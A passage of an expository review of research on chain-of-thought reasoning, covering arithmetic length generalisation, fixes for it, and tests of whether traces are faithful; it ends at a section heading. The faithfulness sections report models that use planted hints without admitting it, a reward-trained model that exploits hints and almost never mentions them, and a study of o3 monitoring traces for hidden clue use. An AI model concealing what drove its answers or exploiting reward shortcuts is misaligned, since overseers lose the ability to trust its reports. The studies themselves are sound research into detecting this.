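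None of these problems was arithmetic, and the models copied fixed proofs instead of developing their own traces through reinforcement learning. The results are still evidence against the assumption that writing down the steps always helps with a task that has many of them.

### A search that is easy to check and hard to learn

Some problems have solutions that anyone can check but no direct method for finding them. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, studied cryptarithms in which symbols replace the digits and another symbol stands for an unknown operation. Checking a proposed key takes only a few sums, but finding the key means trying assignments and backtracking when they lead to contradictions.

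Patel wrote a program that solved 71% of the puzzles, turned the program's search into written steps, and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Patel tried eleven designs for these traces, but the model never solved more than 7% of the puzzles. Reinforcement learning and training the model on its own correct solutions didn't help. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the model failed within its training distribution. A tester who gave such a model only longer puzzles might have blamed their length for the failure.

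Depending on the type of line, 97% to 100% of the calculations in the traces were correct, but the conclusions drawn from them were right only 16% to 57% of the time. The model had learned what an elimination step looks like but not when to eliminate. In one trace, it was looking for a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then concluded on the same line that nothing matched.

Patel revealed half or all of the key to test whether the search was responsible. Accuracy was 3% with none of the key, 4.8% with half, and 57.1% with all of it. The last two figures each come from only 42 puzzles, but the jump between them is far too large to be due to chance.

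These experiments don't fully support the title. All outputs had to fit within 7,680 tokens, which is short for a search. Patel also tested two much larger models without fine-tuning, and one of them hit the token limit on all 20 puzzles. The 30-billion-parameter model also learned a different search, for rules that transform strings of bits. Handwritten traces gave about 5% accuracy on that task, while two rounds of training on the model's own successful traces raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.8%. For cryptarithms, the team that won the competition where the puzzles originated avoided most of the search by having its model memorize possible solutions for 4,205 patterns of symbols. The model then only had to recall those candidates and check them in its trace.

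### What a failing trace looks like

Traces usually remain fluent when they fail. Zhao and colleagues trained models on four-letter strings. When given three or five letters, the models added or removed letters, producing traces that resembled those in training. The equivalent error in arithmetic is dropping a digit when copying a nine-digit number to the next line. Every later column may still add up correctly, so a checker has to compare the length of each copied number with the original.

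A model can also leave out the end of a calculation. In one proof by a model from Tong and colleagues, everything matched the reference until the model chose a rule that didn't apply. It then marked the proof complete several steps early, in well-formed Lean notation. Checking that a long addition has a line for every column catches these omissions.

Among the cryptarithm traces that proposed and tested candidates, 69% repeated an earlier attempt exactly, because the model kept no record of what it had tried. Loops often end in truncation, when the output reaches its limit before an answer appears. On the pigeonhole problems, 49.4% of traces never produced an answer. Tong and colleagues counted these as wrong, which is reasonable for someone who needs an answer. But a truncated trace may be valid up to the cutoff, and a tester should rerun some of them with a higher limit before concluding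 that the model can't do the steps.

A trace can have any of these faults and still end in a correct answer. Tong and colleagues replayed 100 traces of each kind in Lean. Among those with correct answers, they accepted the whole trace for 84% of the statements with any connectives, but only 39% of the "if … then" statements.

### Frontier models and long calculations

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models had run out of output space. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. Lawsen also pointed out that the models had lost marks for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles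 that had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat for three. The second objection is correct. The first explains only part of the result, since the original study also found that models reasoned for less time on the hardest puzzles when they still had room to continue.

Long multiplication raises the same difficulty. Dziri and colleagues' scratchpads ran to about 250 tokens for products with at most six pairs of digits, or roughly 40 tokens per pair. At that rate, multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes about 16,000 tokens, and two 100-digit numbers about 400,000. A test of very long products therefore has to state the output limit, since a model may fail because it runs out of tokens rather than because it makes an arithmetic error.

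In 2023, GPT-4 correctly solved 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems without worked examples, and ChatGPT solved 55%. Those figures are too old to apply to the reasoning models of late 2026, and none of the studies above tested such models on multiplying long numbers.

Anyone who needs an accuracy figure for a current model will have to measure it, increasing the length of each number separately. Testers should switch off any calculator or code interpreter, because running `347 * 28` as code doesn't show that the model can follow a written method. If the provider hides the full trace, an outside tester can score only the answers.

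## Why traces fail on longer problems and what repairs them

A model that can do every step of a calculation can do the whole calculation, as long as the steps of a long problem resemble the ones it learned from. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, state this condition as a theorem. They consider a model that has learned single steps but has never met a complete trace of the task it now faces. It writes one step at a time, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Its error on the whole task then satisfies

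R ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Number of steps, with the answer as the last one |
| k | Number of tokens in each step |
| Rᵢ | Average loss per token on step i when all earlier steps are correct |
| R | Average loss per token on the answer when the model relies on its own earlier steps |
| B | The largest loss that one token can have |

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, capped at B. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and about 0.69 (log 2) when it is one half.

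The proof uses the average loss on each step to limit how often that step goes wrong. The software picks the most probable token, so it can pick a wrong one only if the correct token has a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least log 2. A step with a mistake therefore has a loss of at least (log 2)/k when averaged over its k tokens. If the average loss on step i is Rᵢ, that step can go wrong in at most a fraction k × Rᵢ / log 2 of problems. The share of problems with any mistake is at most the sum of these fractions, and the loss on each of those problems is at most B. For example, with 10 tokens per step and an average loss of 0.0001, a step goes wrong at most 0.14% of the time, so at most about 7% of 50-step traces contain a mistake. Unlike pⁿ, this calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent.

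The losses Rᵢ have to come from the steps that the new problem contains. If the training steps have a different distribution, the bound needs an extra term for each step:

dᵢ = the largest value of |R(ψ, Dᵢ) − R(ψ, Qᵢ)| over all models ψ

Here Qᵢ is the distribution of step i in training, Dᵢ is its distribution in the new problem, and R(ψ, Dᵢ) is the average loss of model ψ on steps from Dᵢ. The sum of these terms goes inside the second bracket, along with an allowance for the limited number of training examples. Because dᵢ covers every model that the architecture allows, it can be very large. If one of those models is right at positions 1 to 100 and wrong from position 101 onwards, dᵢ could be close to B. The theorem would then give no guarantee for longer traces, though this wouldn't imply that the trained network fails on them.

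### From short chains to long ones

Liang and colleagues tested these ideas by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on strings of six symbols. Each problem lists operations to carry out in order, such as reversing the string or removing repeated symbols. The three training sets each contained about 5,000 steps, arranged in problems of different lengths. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

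| Training problems | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

Models that wrote their steps did far better on long chains, but the first row also shows the effect of shifted steps. If single steps were equally hard in every problem and errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy on three steps would reach about 77% on nine, but it reached only 22.3%. A likely reason is that a nine-step problem begins with nine operations on the list, while the one-step training problems had only one.

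In the normal format, each line of the trace gives the current string and the operations still to do. Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations, so the model had to work out the next operation from the question and its earlier lines. Average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step ones. The theorem assumes that the text before each step contains everything the step needs. The shorter format still contained that information, but the model had to find its place in a list, which gets harder as the list grows.

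### A correct rule applied to the wrong digit

A longer arithmetic trace changes the steps in three ways, even when the rule for adding a column stays the same.

Longer problems can put tokens at positions that never occurred in training. Many transformers mark a token's position by adding to its embedding a list of numbers learned for that position. If no training text went past position 500, training never adjusted the list for position 501. Wei (2026) points out in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that such a network must also learn that the rule for adding a column is the same at the 200th token as at the 100th.

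The distance between matching digits also grows with the length of the numbers. In 347+285, with one token per digit, the 4 and the 8 in the tens column are four tokens apart. In a sum of two nine-digit numbers, matching digits are ten apart. A network that learned to look four to six tokens back will fetch the wrong digit and may then add it correctly.

Finally, later steps have more written steps before them. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) separated this from the length of the question by giving every problem 24 links between 24 points. The model had to decide whether two of the points were connected, writing down each point as it followed the links. Training problems took 6 steps and test problems took 12. The model was soon perfect on the training problems but failed on the longer paths, although each step still only required finding the next point.

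Large language models also lose track of which numbers they have added in ordinary sums. *Shattered Compositionality*, by Zhao and colleagues, describes a model that correctly wrote out 64 + 256 + 32 + 32 + 16 + 48 + 64 + 48 + 32 and then added the numbers one at a time. It added the second 48 twice and ended with 640 instead of 592. Every addition in the trace was correct, so only a comparison with the original list would reveal the mistake.

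### Labels that tie digits to their places

One repair gives the network the information it needs to find the right digit. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) replaces ordinary positions with labels that follow the structure of the sum, a method called position coupling. It combines this method with a scratchpad of running totals, which Kasliwal later suggested for adding partial products. For 57 + 48 + 96, the text is `057+048+096=000>750>501>102`. The digits of each total are reversed, so `750` stands for 57 and `501` for 105.

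| Text | `057` | `048` | `096` | `000` | `750` | `501` | `102` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for each digit's place | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 |
| Label for the number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All the units digits have the place label 2, however far apart they are. The second label pairs each number with the total it must be added to, so 96 and 105 both have a 3. To write the next digit, the network needs the matching digits of one number and one total, plus any carry. During training, Cho and colleagues shifted the labels by random amounts so that the network also learned the larger labels that long problems require. They had to choose the largest label in advance, which limits how long a problem the network can handle.

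The networks trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. One with two layers and two attention heads per layer reached at least 90% median accuracy on every problem size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits each, and the standard six-layer network reached at least 67.8%. An answer counted as correct only if the whole trace was correct, which for the largest problems meant 1,023 tokens without an error. At that length, 90% accuracy corresponds to roughly one mistake per 10,000 tokens.

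The repair needed both the scratchpad and the new labels. Without the scratchpad, accuracy was close to zero outside the training range, with or without the new labels. With the scratchpad but other ways of marking position, the networks could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits each. Cho and colleagues also found that the repaired network mostly attended to one place in the question and one in the trace, while a network without a scratchpad attended to all eleven numbers in an eleven-number sum. They proved that one layer with four heads is enough in principle, so the obstacle is not a lack of computing power.

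Multiplication needed a scratchpad with two stages and a third set of labels. For 37 × 925, the network first writes the products of 37 with 5, 2 and 9, then adds them one by one, shifting each to its proper place. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, it multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%.

### Rewriting the whole state

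Another way to keep steps alike is to copy everything that the next step needs into each line. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, modelled their traces on a Turing machine, whose tape changes in only one place at a time. In their format, 29 + 57 would become:

`29+57 | 2j+5h(1,6) | c+f(0,86) | 86`

The letters a to j stand for 0 to 9 and mark the digits in use, so `j` marks the 9 and `h` marks the 7. The brackets hold the carry and the answer so far. The next line drops the used digits and marks the 2 and the 5.

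This turns most of the work into copying. A network can copy without using absolute positions by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the previous line, then writing whatever followed them there. Hou and colleagues used a position scheme suited to this method, in which some attention heads attend only to the nearest few tokens and the others attend to the whole text without position marks. When generating long traces, they also dropped old text to keep the network's input within the 500 tokens used in training.

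A network trained on numbers of up to 50 digits added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. It also multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit and three-digit numbers with about 97% accuracy, though only the first number was longer than in training. Results on longer sums varied considerably between training runs.

Copying by matching has a weakness with repeated digits, because a string such as 4444 matches in several places. Hou and colleagues' proof that transformers can carry out such programs excludes these repeated strings, and their random test numbers would rarely have contained long ones. Tests of this format should include numbers with repeated digits. The traces are also long. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 100 lines averaging some 150 digits, or roughly 15,000 tokens. Hou and colleagues call the traces cumbersome and present the results as evidence that length generalisation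 is possible, not as a practical method.

Abbe and colleagues' *inductive scratchpad* goes further by hiding the old lines. The network writes each new state from only the question and the latest state, with positions renumbered as if the latest state came directly after the question. A step late in the trace then looks like an early one. This repaired the failure on the 12-step paths. For addition, one version extended the range from 10 digits to 18. Another extended it from 4 digits to 26, but needed random extra tokens in the question and a less natural layout.

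### A fresh context for each subproblem

Some calculations divide into subproblems instead of a single series of states. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, let a model open a new, empty context for each subproblem. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, the model starts a second run of itself with only the expression square(double(2)). The second run starts a third for double(2). The third run returns 4, the second returns 6, because 16 is 6 modulo 10, and the first adds 1 to get 7. A run receives only the result of the run it called, without the working.

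Yang and colleagues compared this with a model that wrote the same calls and results in one continuous trace. Both were six-layer transformers trained on problems whose complete traces had at most 595 tokens.

| Trace length relative to the 595-token limit | Recursive calls | One continuous trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
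| 1.5–2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2–2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5–3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3–5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

In a separate test, the models trained on calls nested up to 10 deep and were then tested on deeper ones. With recursive calls, accuracy stayed high even at more than twice the training depth, while with continuous traces it fell steadily. Recursion had little advantage on test problems from the same range as the training problems once the models had enough data.

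The length comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by a long history. These transformers learn a separate embedding for each position, so a continuous trace of more than 595 tokens reaches positions whose embeddings were never trained. Each recursive call starts again at the first position. The untrained embeddings could largely explain the sudden drop just past the limit, and a continuous trace with a better position scheme might have stayed accurate for longer.

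Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence that visible history can mislead a model. They built training problems in which an irrelevant part of the trace always agreed with the answer. In one set, a subproblem returned a value z, and the model had to raise z to the fourth power and add a second number. In every training problem, they chose the second number to make the answer equal z, so a model could answer correctly by copying z. For example, when z was 3, its fourth power was 1 modulo 10 and the second number was 2, so the answer was 3.

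When the second number was changed in the test, the model with the continuous trace still answered z 92.7% of the time and was right only 7% of the time. The recursive model, which was given the fourth power but not z itself, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such designs, the continuous model scored at least 99.7% in training conditions and no more than 14.7% after the change, while the recursive model stayed at 86% or above. The designs included shortcuts on purpose, so the results don't measure how often such shortcuts occur in ordinary training data.

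Recursion helps only when the individual steps resemble those in training. The longest single context in training had 115 tokens, and some of the longest test problems needed longer ones. When Yang and colleagues excluded those problems, accuracy in the last row of the table rose from 76.4% to 85.0%.

### Changing the layout or the network

The widest ranges come from networks that must treat every position alike. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) places two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its row's and column's digits. The values then shift diagonally into a single column, where those for the same binary place add up and carries move to the next cell. Each cell's update uses only its own value and those of its immediate neighbours.

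Wei used a neural cellular automaton with 321 adjustable parameters. This small network applies the same rule to every cell and rounds the results to whole numbers after each update. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it made no errors at any length tested, up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits). The tests used 50 pairs of numbers at each of the longer lengths.

The layout already contained the product of every pair of digits, and training gave the network the correct next grid for each example, so it only had to learn how to move, add and carry. Five other networks, including small transformers, learned to predict every next grid in training perfectly, yet fell to 0% on larger problems when they had to repeat the step. Their perfect scores on training steps were therefore no evidence that the same step would work on a bigger grid. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to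 attention, which divides its weight among all the cells, so the weights change with the size of the grid. The largest of these transformers had only 6,625 parameters, and a bigger one might behave differently.

For addition, Wei used a similar network with 99 parameters. After training on 16-bit numbers, it added million-bit numbers without error. A carry can move only one place per update, so the number of updates depended on how far carries had to travel. Adding random million-bit numbers took 22 updates, while adding 1 to a string of a million ones took 1,000,001.

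Instead of a text trace, these networks produce intermediate grids that serve a similar purpose. Each grid contains whole numbers that anyone can recompute, and the network, unlike a transformer with a scratchpad, computes its next step from that grid alone.

### What the designer has to know

All these repairs rely on someone knowing how to do the calculation. Position coupling requires the designer to know which digits belong together, and Cho and colleagues name this as its main limitation. Hou and colleagues' format can express any algorithm, but the training traces have to come from a program that can already do the calculation. Wei's networks need the correct result of each update. Recursive calls leave the designer more freedom over the details, but the training examples still have to show where one subproblem ends and the next begins.

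This is no obstacle for addition and multiplication, and a calculator would be simpler. The repairs would be more useful for problems that combine familiar operations in ways nobody has written down. Liang and colleagues tested a limited version of this. They taught the model one operation only in single-step problems and left it out of all the multi-step training problems. The model then solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. Somebody still had to specify the operations and the format for recording the state.

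Training is harder when a network must find its own steps. Abbe and colleagues proved, for a version of their link-following task and an idealized form of training, that a scratchpad doesn't help if nobody supervises its content, and the network never does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes random initial weights, so it doesn't cover reasoning models, which have already had a lot of practice writing steps when reinforcement learning begins. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model trained to work from its latest state on some tasks might do the same on new ones, but they didn't test this.

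## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

In the scratchpad for 29 + 57, the line after the units column is `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1`. To test whether the model uses the carry it just wrote, a researcher can change the line to `2 + 5 , 6 C: 0` and let the model continue. If the model uses the written carry, it adds 2 + 5 + 0 and answers 76. If it answers 86, it got the carried 1 from somewhere other than that line.

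### What 76 and 86 show

An answer of 76 is good evidence that the answer depends on the written carry, provided the model almost never writes 76 with an unedited trace.

An answer of 86 is ambiguous. The model may not use written carries, either because it adds 9 and 7 again from the first line or because its answer was fixed before it wrote anything. It may also use written carries normally but detect that 0 doesn't fit 9 + 7 and correct the mistake. A reader can't distinguish these cases unless the model writes out the correction.

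Deleting the first line, `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0`, helps to separate the two. The text then starts at `2 + 5 , 6 C: 0`, which contains everything the next step needs but not the 9 and the 7. A model that can use written carries should now answer 76, and should answer 86 when the same line has its original carry of 1. A model that ignores the carry will give the same answer to both versions. If the shortened text with the correct carry doesn't lead to 86, the model has probably failed because the starting point is unfamiliar, and the control is invalid.

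The researcher has to run the network again on the shortened text. Blocking later tokens from attending to the first line is not enough, because the network computed its activations for `2 + 5` while the 9 and the 7 were visible, and those activations may contain the correct carry. Even a clean result shows only that the model can use a written carry. That result makes correction the more likely explanation for the original 86, but the model might still use the question's digits instead whenever they are available.

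### Five ways to intervene

Changing a carry is one of several tests researchers use. The first four tests in the table alter the trace, and the last alters the question.

| Test | What the researcher does | If the answer changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | Changes one step and lets the model continue | The answer depends on that step | The model ignored the step or corrected it |
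| Cut the trace short | Asks for the answer after only some of the steps | The missing steps mattered | The model had already settled on the answer, or could finish without writing |
| Paraphrase | Has another model reword the steps | The wording carried information, or the paraphrase lost some content | The answer probably doesn't rely on a code in the wording |
| Replace | Substitutes dots or another problem's trace | The content mattered | The model didn't need that content |
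| Plant a hint | Adds a suggested answer to the question | The hint probably influenced the answer, so the trace should mention it | The test shows nothing about the trace |

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the first four to a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

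The table below shows how much the answers depended on the trace in five of the sets. A score of 0 means the intervention never changed the answer, and higher scores mean it changed the answer more often.

| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Score, trace cut short | Score, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
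| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The algebra answers depended most on the trace. On the logic questions, changing the trace often changed the answer even though the trace hardly improved accuracy, so a model can rely on a trace that helps it little. The last column may be too low because some of the inserted mistakes were not real mistakes. The model that wrote them produced a plausible mistake only about 80% of the time or slightly more.

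Paraphrasing the traces barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Replacing them with dots gave no improvement over answering directly, at least in this 2023 model.

Lanham and colleagues also tested addition, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, but they only compared the model's answers with and without a trace. The two answers matched more often in larger models and on easier sums. This comparison measures whether a model needs the trace more than whether it uses it. A model that can add 29 and 57 without a trace will answer 86 both times, even if it uses the written carries when it has a trace. Changing a carry would show whether the model uses it, but they didn't edit the addition traces.

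### Hints that the trace leaves out

The hint test goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing features, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, to prompts. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, while their chains of thought gave other reasons. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts this work and its best-known successor, a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions containing six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it. A model that had learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

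These rates vary between models. Young ran similar tests on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, and they mentioned influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Part of the variation may come from the marking, because deciding whether a trace acknowledges a hint takes judgement. In an earlier comparison by Young, three automatic methods marked the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models, so the low figures for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 may still be an improvement on those models.

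A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without working anything out, so its failure to mention the hint may reveal little about whether it would also hide a calculation. The evaluation nonprofit METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* by replacing the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose integer answers would be almost impossible to guess. The researchers used problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. If the model now got the problem right, it had presumably used the clue.

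The 131 clues ranged from trivial to fairly complex. One was an email exchange about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The answer to the mathematics problem was the pasta's original length plus 4, which is 15. For each clue, METR measured how often the model could work out the answer without writing anything. It then examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without a trace. The model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three of these runs, and METR was not certain about those.

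This result uses a looser standard than Chen and colleagues' test. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model claims that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace gives a false account of where the numbers came from, but it shows the calculation, so METR counted such traces as faithful under the looser standard. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even on complex clues.

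METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problems and traces, without the clues, and judge whether the model had solved each problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did about as well on trivial clues, presumably because a trace that skips the mathematics looks suspicious even if it never mentions a clue. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. This is a weakness because the prompt could also have made the models more open about what they were doing.

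*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises another objection to the hint test. It takes cases where a model used a hint without mentioning it, replaces the whole trace with three dots, and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. By that standard, a trace can be faithful while leaving out the hint. But a changed answer shows only that the model needed something in the trace, and someone who reads the trace to find out why the model chose its answer would still miss the hint.

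### From question to trace to answer

Editing a carry and planting a hint test different properties. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines both properties, and a third, by tracing how information gets from the question to the answer. A trace is faithful if all of this information passes through the written steps, and unfaithful if some of it bypasses them.

| Property | Formal condition | In the sum 29 + 57 |
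|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A \| C) is low | Someone who sees only the trace can tell that the answer is 86 |
| Completeness | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 | Once the trace is known, the question adds nothing that helps to predict the answer |
| Necessity | A depends causally on C | Changing the trace changes the answer |

P is the question, C is the trace and A is the answer. H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the trace, and I(P; A | C) is how much also knowing the question would reduce that uncertainty. An unmentioned hint violates completeness. A model that answers 86 regardless of the written carry violates necessity, even though its trace may be sufficient and complete.

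To test this, Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter model on multiplication and division problems. Each problem included a line saying that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer, and the guess was correct 75% of the time. The model's accuracy levelled off near 75%, about what it would get by always copying the guess. It followed wrong guesses increasingly often as training went on, but its traces seldom referred to them.

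The researchers then changed how the model learned from its rewards. In their most successful version, only the positions in the trace contributed directly to the parameter updates. The model mentioned the professor's guess much more often and was right more often when the guess was wrong. To check that the model was using the guess it mentioned, they changed the number either in the question or in the trace, for example by doubling it or reversing its sign. With ordinary training, the answer became increasingly sensitive to the copy in the question. With the new method, changing the copy in the trace affected the answer at least about as much as changing the one in the question.

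Their attempt to measure necessity by hiding the trace was less successful. They compared two models on science questions with hints. When a hint had changed its answer, one model mentioned the hint 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. Hiding the trace should have affected the first model's answers more, but it affected them less. Another measure, which hid the question instead, became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. Models are often nearly certain about short sums, so anyone who uses these measures on arithmetic should check the results against direct edits.

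### Training on another problem's steps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found that training models on irrelevant traces helped them a great deal, which it should not do if models use traces as working memory. The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. Some models learned to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. Others learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze was paired with a trace from another maze.

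Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the type used in training, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 83.3% for models trained on swapped traces. When trained on a second type of maze, the correct-trace model solved 56.2% and the swapped-trace model 89.1%. None of the swapped-trace models' traces were valid. Further reinforcement learning on the second type raised the correct-trace model's accuracy to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

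One objection is that these were small models trained from scratch on a single puzzle, whereas a large model has already learned from human text what a line such as 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 means. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B and got largely consistent results, which weakens this objection. A stronger objection is that the traces in the swapped data had no connection to the right path, so the models had to learn to find the path without using the trace's content. Their success doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces also ignores their content.

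The results differ for arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues made similar changes to the traces in their training set of artificial word problems, which had at most 15 operations each. In the "shuffled" versions, they jumbled the words and numbers in the first part of each trace and left the later steps intact.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
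|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Models trained on another problem's traces did slightly worse than models that wrote no trace. They solved almost every problem with up to four operations, which a model can apparently do without written steps. On long problems, they scored close to the roughly 15% that a program would get by always answering 0, because the problems use arithmetic modulo 23. The trace's content therefore clearly had to be correct to help with long calculations.

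The trace didn't have to be entirely correct, however. Models trained with the first 10% of sentences shuffled did as well as those trained on correct traces. With 30% shuffled, they did worse, but still better than models that wrote no trace. A checker would have rejected every trace that either group produced. The shuffled part still contained the right names and values, and the steps after it were well formed, so the model may still have had the information it needed. Lee and colleagues' small models likewise learned to add despite random carries in their training traces.

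*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) varies the corruption more systematically. It fine-tunes models on 360 datasets in which the trace, the final answer or both are wrong, and on one error-free dataset for comparison. The faulty datasets differ in the type of error, whether it affects the first or the last equation, and how much of the data contains it, from 10% to 100%. Subsequent reinforcement learning can undo the effect of the corrupted reasoning. In the mazes, by contrast, reinforcement learning raised the swapped models' accuracy but left their traces entirely invalid.

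### Steps written after the answer is settled

A model might reach its answer early and go on writing as if it were still working. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call such text performative in *Reasoning Theater*. They looked for it in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using three methods to predict the final answer at each point in the trace. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's activations. They also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. Finally, they asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

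On general-knowledge exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start of the trace, long before a reader could tell the answer from the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout the trace in 215 of 522 cases. In one of these, the question was what people meant by "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction stayed the same.

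On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from the activations and from the text at about the same rate. GPT-OSS still showed a gap, but a smaller one than on the exam questions. Even on the hard questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 80% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy and saved half the tokens, which means much of the text came after the answer was fairly settled. The model reconsidered or backtracked about half as often in traces where confidence stayed high throughout, which suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty.

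Boppana and colleagues didn't test arithmetic, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, included competition mathematics among their seven sets of questions. At each step, they checked whether the model's activations already favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. Across nine models, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement on the mathematics problems ranged from 53% to 74%. In 58% of mismatches, the model had apparently settled on an answer and the text continued without affecting it. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged.

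This method counts the model as committed once its activations give the correct answer's token a probability above 30%. Another answer could still be more likely at that point, so the method may count some models as committed too early. Li and colleagues report similar results for thresholds from 10% to 50%.

A researcher can run a similar test on 29 + 57 by interrupting the model after each line of the trace and asking for the answer. If the model outputs 86 after the first line, it didn't need the later lines. It could still use them when they are present, so this test can't replace editing the carry.

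### Steps that look important and steps that matter

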